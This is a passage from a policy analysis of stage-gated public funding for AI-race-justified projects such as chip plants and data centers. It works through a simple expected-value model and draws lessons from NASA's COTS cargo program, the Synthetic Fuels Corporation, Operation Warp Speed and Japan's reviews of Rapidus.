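Neither chamber's bill has become law. The Energy Department has been running at 2026 levels under a stopgap that expires on December 11. On December 8, House appropriators released a bill to extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027 (House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The bill includes full-year money only for Congress and for military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026).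 If it passes, the department will be nearly halfway through the fiscal year before it knows its budget.

Annual funding makes the mission easy to slow down, but it is spread across some 15 agencies, so Congress would find it hard to end with one vote, the way it ended the supersonic transport. A future president could revoke the order, but each agency could then keep whatever it liked under another name, much as DARPA's computing research outlived Strategic Computing. The law Gil wants would make revocation harder, though Congress would still have to fund the mission each year. It would also let Congress define what doubling means while the first projects are still under way.

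## Funding in stages: how it works and when it fails

The Energy Department plans to use nine-month Genesis awards to decide which teams deserve much larger ones. A funder that pays in stages can stop after the first if the results are bad, but reviewing them delays further funding even when they are good. Whether staging is worth the delay depends on how likely the race argument is to be right, how much harm the delay would do, and whether the funder would really stop after bad results.

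### What a gate is worth

Suppose a project costs $3 billion in its first stage and $7 billion in its second. Once finished, it is worth $20 billion if the race premise is true and $2 billion if it is false. The first stage reveals which, but waiting for the answer costs d if the premise is true. The net results, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Premise true | Premise false |
|---|---|---|
| Commit everything at once | +10 | −8 |
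| Decide after stage one | 10 − d | −3 |

Staging saves $5 billion when the premise is false and costs d when it is true. If p is the probability that it is true, committing everything at once is better only if

p × d > (1 − p) × 5

With p at 0.4, committing everything at once beats staging only if d is more than $7.5 billion. Even then, the funder would do better not to start, because the single commitment loses an average of $0.8 billion. Staging gains an average of $2.2 billion − 0.4d, so it is worth doing as long as d is below $5.5 billion. A gate can therefore justify a project that would lose money on average as a single commitment, so supporters of the race argument have a reason to want gates.

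All this assumes that the funder stops when it should. If q is the chance that it enforces the gate, the average saving when the premise is false falls from 5 to 5 × q:

| Chance that the premise is true | Average result of committing at once | Delay cost that justifies committing at once, if q is 1 | The same, if q is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | +2.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | +6.4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

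The largest delay cost that staging can justify approaches zero as q does. The funder then pays for the whole project regardless of what it learns, and the gate only delays the project. If p is 0.4 and the delay costs $1 billion, the staged project is worth starting only if q is at least 0.4.

For a commercial data center, d is fairly small. It would be $1.1 billion here, using the Carnegie model's figure of 5.5% for a one-year delay. If losing the race would cost $18 billion, d is $18 billion multiplied by the increase in the chance of losing caused by the review. For d to reach $7.5 billion, the review would have to raise that chance by 42 percentage points. At p = 0.8, an increase of seven points would be enough, so people who are already confident in the race premise can reasonably object to even a short review.

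### Cargo for the space station

In the mid-2000s NASA needed a new way to supply the International Space Station, because it planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010. It budgeted $500 million for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a program to help companies develop cargo spacecraft. According to GAO's *NASA* (2009), each company proposed milestones, negotiated them with NASA, and received a fixed sum after completing each one. Companies had to cover any cost overruns themselves.

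The first awards, in August 2006, went to SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Some of the early milestones required the companies to raise private money. In its history of the program, NASA calls this an "exit ramp" because the agency could leave before it had spent much. Rocketplane Kistler missed several financial and technical milestones, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007. The program's manager said NASA had spent a year trying to give the company every chance, according to Space.com's *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately*. NASA reopened the remaining $175 million to competition within days, and Orbital Sciences won an award the following February.

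| Company | Original award | Final sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $278 million | $396 million | Completed all 40 milestones by August 2012 |
| Rocketplane Kistler | $207 million | $32.1 million | Dropped in October 2007 |
| Orbital Sciences | $170 million | $288 million | Completed its last milestones in September 2013 |

Most of the sums come from *Commercial Cargo* (2013), a report by NASA's inspector general. SpaceX's milestone count is from *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013), and Orbital's finish is from The Space Review's *Life after COTS*. The two successful companies received more than their original awards because NASA added milestones, but they paid more than half of the development costs themselves.

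SpaceX ran nearly three years late and Orbital more than two. If NASA had treated every deadline as final, it could have lost both. It was strict with the company that couldn't raise its share of the money but lenient with those that were only slow. In hindsight, that looks like the right choice.

NASA also bypassed one of its own gates. It had planned to buy cargo deliveries only after the companies had demonstrated their spacecraft, but in December 2008 it signed contracts worth $3.5 billion for 20 flights. By May 2013 Orbital had received 70% of the price of its first three deliveries but had not yet made its demonstration flight. The inspector general thought NASA had paid about $150 million too early. A senior NASA official replied that the risk of starting the hardware late was much greater than the financial risk. In the model's terms, the official was arguing that p × d was large.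 GAO had evidence for this, reporting that without new American spacecraft the station would be about 40 metric tons short of cargo between 2010 and 2015. Orbital's demonstration succeeded that September, but a serious failure would have supported the inspector general's view.

NASA used its funding gates to check the companies' performance, but not whether the program was still needed. To encourage private investment, it gave up the usual right to terminate for convenience. It could end an agreement only by mutual consent, if the company missed its milestones, or for reasons beyond NASA's control, such as Congress refusing the money. It had no right to stop just because it no longer needed the spacecraft. This was a fairly safe promise because the space station was already in orbit and needed supplies. The same promise would be much riskier for a funder whose whole case rests on a disputed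 race.

### Synthetic fuels after the oil shock

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980, after oil prices had more than doubled in about two years, to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. The law set production goals equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation had about $20 billion for the first phase. Congress could release up to $68 billion more once the corporation had submitted a strategy based on what it had learned.

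The premise was that oil would keep getting scarcer and more expensive, but the price began falling in the early 1980s, and companies abandoned one project after another. The corporation signed only a handful of contracts. Conflict-of-interest allegations and resignations damaged its reputation, and for part of 1984 it had too few directors to make awards. The Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for it, and Congress was worried about the deficit. Congress never released the second phase of funding, and in December 1985 it voted to close the corporation, which shut the following April.

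In *A New Technology Policy for the United States?* (1993), the economist Murray Weidenbaum, a former adviser to President Reagan, put the federal loss on synthetic fuels at $3 billion. He also quoted Linda Cohen and Roger Noll's verdict that the program "had a quality of madness to it" and that its goals were unattainable from the start. Their criticism of the first phase is hard to dispute, but the gate before the second phase kept a program authorized for up to $88 billion from losing far more.

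Congress was partly lucky, because the corporation had moved so slowly that it had little to defend by 1985. If oil prices had kept rising, the same slowness would have been expensive. The premise was also unusually easy to check, since anyone could look up the price of oil and no contractor could influence it. No comparable number shows whether a lead in AI will last.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into natural gas, had no such gate. The Energy Department guaranteed about $2 billion of loans for it, so the government was committed to the whole plant once construction was under way. The plant opened in 1984 at a cost of roughly $2.1 billion. Gas prices then fell, and the department rejected the owners' proposal for more help. In August 1985 the owners defaulted on about $1.5 billion of debt.

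The department took over the plant and in 1988 sold it to Basin Electric, a power cooperative, for $85 million in cash, about 4% of what the plant had cost, plus a share of future profits. Basin added fertilizer production and sold captured carbon dioxide to oil fields, and the plant was still operating 40 years after it opened.

### When to pay before the results

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines, did the opposite of staging. A company normally waits for the results of large trials before it prepares for mass production, because many vaccines fail. In 2020 the government paid for production capacity and doses while the trials were still running. It backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, so that one technical problem would be less likely to make them all fail.

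The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized two of the vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the program began, and a third in February 2021. It authorized a fourth, from Novavax, in July 2022, and never authorized the other two. Haste also led to waste in manufacturing. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant mixed up ingredients from two vaccines and ruined up to 15 million doses.

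The program could afford a lot of waste. Novavax's agreement was worth $1.6 billion. If its vaccine had a one-in-three chance of working, paying early made sense if waiting would have cost more than $3.2 billion. The American economy was producing about $21 trillion a year, so 1% of one month's output was worth $17.5 billion. This comparison doesn't count any lives saved.

That comparison overstates the value of the sixth vaccine, since another one might have worked anyway. If all six had independent one-in-three chances, there was only about a 4% chance that Novavax's would be the *only* success. Paying early for that possibility alone would make sense if it avoided a delay costing about $35 billion, or two months at the same rate, which was still plausible in 2020.

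The government sped up its spending on the vaccines but still waited for large trials and an FDA decision before allowing their wide use. Pfizer's order put taxpayers at even less risk, because the government owed the $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only after authorization and delivery. Pfizer could still invest knowing that it had a buyer if the vaccine worked.

Parallel spending made sense for Warp Speed because thousands of people were dying, which made the harm from delay visible, and because the trials would give a fairly clear answer within months. Supporters of an AI race have to infer the harm from delay from a forecast, and no trial will settle the matter by a fixed date. A government that copied Warp Speed's early spending for a chip plant would have no comparable test to limit what it spent.

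### Japan's reviews of Rapidus

Rapidus is a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips, the current leading edge, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Japan wants a domestic supply in case of a crisis over Taiwan and hopes to profit from demand for AI. In April 2026, total state support since fiscal 2022 rose to as much as 2.454 trillion yen, or about $15 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026).

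On paper, Japan has stronger gates than any of the American programs above. The Industrial Structure Council, which advises the economy ministry (METI), set them out in *選定事業者の選定に係る答申について* (2025). Officials must report to an expert committee at least every three months. They must check technical progress and whether the market and the competition still match the assumptions in Rapidus's plan. Before each new investment, they must confirm that the plan is still sound and that the company needs the money. The government also holds a golden share, which lets it veto major decisions such as a merger.

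So far, every publicly reported review has ended with the project continuing:

| Date | Review or news | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The council approves the plan, though no customer has firmly committed | Government plans over 1 trillion yen more for fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
| April 2026 | After an outside review, METI approves the year's research budget | 631.5 billion yen |
| June 2026 | METI announces another purchase of shares | 150 billion yen |
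| October 2026 | METI reportedly considers buying more shares in 2028 and 2029 | 250 billion yen |
| December 2026 | Rapidus postpones AI data center chips to 2028 or later | No reported cut |

The 2025 figure is from Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025), which also reports that the company's planned investment had grown from roughly 5 trillion yen to 7 trillion. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) reports the April approval, and Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports the June purchase. 권 (2026) summarizes Japanese press reports of the October proposal in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*.

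No review is publicly known to have slowed the project or reduced a payment. This may simply be because Rapidus had been meeting its milestones. It released an early version of its design kit, the files customers need to design chips for the plant, on schedule in December 2025. In April, METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) found no change in the market large enough to require a new plan. Officials also keep the company's commercial information confidential, so they may have demanded changes that outsiders can't see.

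Other signs suggest that q is low. Daishiro Yamagiwa, who leads the ruling party's group on chips, told The Japan Times (2024) that a delay from 2027 to 2028 "won't matter to us". The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has promised to "spare no effort" to make mass production succeed. In METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), both Akazawa and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi call Rapidus a national project that must succeed. It would be awkward for METI to then announce that Rapidus had failed a review.

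The council also ran a stress test of what would happen if production started late, prices fell or customers left. It concluded that Rapidus would need more money but could still become profitable if the government and private investors supplied it. That may be true, but the council identified no result so bad that Japan should stop funding the company.

In November 2026, Bloomberg and Jiji reported technical delays at Rapidus, which the company and the ministry denied. Akazawa pointed to a September assessment by outside experts, according to FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Rapidus split the start of production into two steps. It kept its target of starting in the second half of fiscal 2027 but moved high-performance chips for AI data centers to 2028 or later, according to 오's *라피더스, 2나노 양산 두 단계로...AI 반도체는 2028년 이후* (2026). Those are the chips most relevant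 to the race argument.

The bigger uncertainty is whether Rapidus can attract customers. It had no committed volume customer in July, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October, *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) described new partnerships with chip design firms that could help it find some.

Rapidus is due to release its full design kit by March 2027, and FACTA reports that the work is going badly. METI has left some details of its support for fiscal 2027 and 2028 open, depending on progress and on how much private money the company raises. If the kit is late and customers still haven't signed, METI will face a harder decision than in earlier reviews about whether to keep funding the company.

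### Designing a gate that can close

The person judging a project should be able to stop it without losing their budget or reputation. NASA's managers could drop Rocketplane Kistler and still have a program, because they could give the money to another company. The FDA could judge vaccines without having to meet Warp Speed's production targets. Japan uses outside experts to review Rapidus, but the ministry that champions the company decides whether to keep funding it.

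Even an independent judge will stop too many projects if blamed only for waste. In the model, abandoning the project after stage one when the premise is true loses $13 billion. If judges make that mistake one time in ten, the average loss is the same as from a delay that costs about $1.3 billion. The panel should therefore hear from people who would be harmed if the project were wrongly ended, such as the military users of a chip plant.

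A gate also has to test the reason for the project, as Intel's original customer milestones apparently did, and not only the construction. Some tests of the rationale are fairly easy to write:

| Next payment for | Usual milestone | Test of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A chip plant | Equipment installed | Customers have ordered a stated share of the output |
| Another data center building | The previous building is running | Users are paying for most of its capacity |
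| A crash program to build AGI | A new model is trained | Rivals with far less computing power are not catching up |

Commercial orders can justify continuing even if there is no race, though they don't prove that there is one. The last test is harder because the evidence is noisy. Suppose a test gives the right answer four times out of five, whichever answer is right. With p at 0.4 and no cost of delay, the staged project's average gain falls from $2.2 billion to about $0.6 billion. A test this noisy is still slightly better than none here, but it wouldn't justify a long wait.

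The parties should agree on the price of leaving before construction starts, when neither can force unfair terms on the other. Britain learned this from Concorde's treaty, which had no exit terms. In the model, a $2 billion termination charge reduces the amount saved by stopping from $5 billion to $3 billion. At p = 0.4, committing at once is then better than staging if delay costs more than $4.5 billion, down from $7.5 billion without the charge.

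Reusable assets have the opposite effect. If the government could sell the results of stage one for $1 billion, stopping would save $6 billion. So it makes sense to start with land, permits and a grid connection that other companies could use, and to order specialized equipment later. Great Plains recovered very little because it had only one use. FACTA has suggested that the Rapidus site could end up as a factory for TSMC, a rival of Rapidus. That would disappoint the project's supporters, but Japan would still get a chip plant.

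Funders can also shorten the delay. They can collect evidence while stage one is under way, so that the review takes weeks instead of months. They can also order a few slow-to-arrive parts before the decision, as a small-scale version of what Warp Speed did. At p = 0.4, ordering $1 billion of parts early wastes an average of $0.6 billion, so it is worth doing if it avoids more than $1.5 billion in delay costs.

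### Will investors accept a gate?

A company that might lose its funding halfway will ask for a higher return or refuse to take part. Suppose it must put $1 billion of its own money into stage one and will lose it if the government stops the project. If the chance of stopping is 60%, the company needs a profit of $1.5 billion when the project continues to break even on average. Paying for that profit would cost the government an average of $0.6 billion (40% of $1.5 billion), the same as promising to refund the $1 billion if it stops the project (60% of $1 billion).

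If investors distrust the government, a refund costs it much less than the profit they would otherwise need. A company that puts the chance of stopping at 80% needs a profit of $4 billion, which would cost the government an average of $1.6 billion. A refund would still cost $0.6 billion. So a government that expects to stop only for good reasons should be willing to agree in advance to a refund, because that would cost it less than the profit investors would demand for the uncertainty.

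Companies should get the refund only if the government's needs change. If they also got it when they failed, they would have little reason to avoid failing. NASA's agreements protected companies if the agency changed its mind, but gave them nothing if they missed a milestone. A program justified by a race could also let the government change its mind and require it to pay the companies if it does.

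Evidence on how much gates deter investors is mixed. SpaceX and Orbital put up more than half of the money for their spacecraft. Five other companies signed unfunded agreements with NASA, then ended them or made little progress, partly because outside investors were hard to find. Public money probably mattered more than the absence of gates. In Japan, 32 mostly private investors put 167.6 billion yen into Rapidus, well above the expected 130 billion, despite the quarterly reviews. They may like the project, but they may also believe the government will never let it fail.

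Annual budgets are a poor substitute for gates because they can cut off good projects as well as bad ones. In *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, Hart studied 53 American energy demonstration projects that began between 2009 and 2011. The 2009 stimulus law funded them without requiring a new vote each year, which gave companies several years of certainty, but the projects had to finish by a fixed date. Hart found that the Energy Department ended underperforming projects more readily than its record from the 1970s would suggest. However, Hart warns that the conditions that made stopping easier may not last, and that large projects could still survive because of their local benefits.

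### Easy milestones and waived ones

Companies prefer milestones that they know they can meet. SpaceX completed its first 14 milestones on time and still finished nearly three years late, because the hardest work came afterward. By September 2008, NASA had paid SpaceX and Orbital about $244 million, or 54% of their original awards, judging by figures from GAO and the inspector general. Neither company's new rocket had flown by then.

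Holding more of the money until the end would protect a funder better, but it would favor large companies that can borrow while they wait, and NASA wanted small companies to compete. A reasonable compromise is to pay early for results the funder can learn from, such as raising private money or testing an engine, and to pay very little for completing a design review. Someone outside the company should propose at least some of the milestones, since the company knows which ones are easy.

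The most serious objection is that officials will waive milestones when enforcing them matters. The Commerce Department removed Intel's milestones when the company was in trouble, and governments will usually find a reason to do the same for a struggling national champion. Sometimes they will be right to do so, since NASA would have gained nothing by dropping SpaceX for being late.

A funder can make waivers harder without forbidding them. The contract could stop payments automatically after a missed gate unless a second body, such as a legislative committee, votes to resume them. It could also require officials to publish a new estimate of the cost to finish and the evidence that the original reason for the project still holds. A rival bidder or another approved use for the money would make cancellation easier, because officials could announce a new project at the same time.

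None of these rules can bind a government that is determined to continue, so officials should estimate q honestly before they choose a staged plan, for instance by checking how often the same ministry has stopped a project of similar size. If it almost never has, they should decide at the start whether the project is worth its full cost, as though there were no gate.
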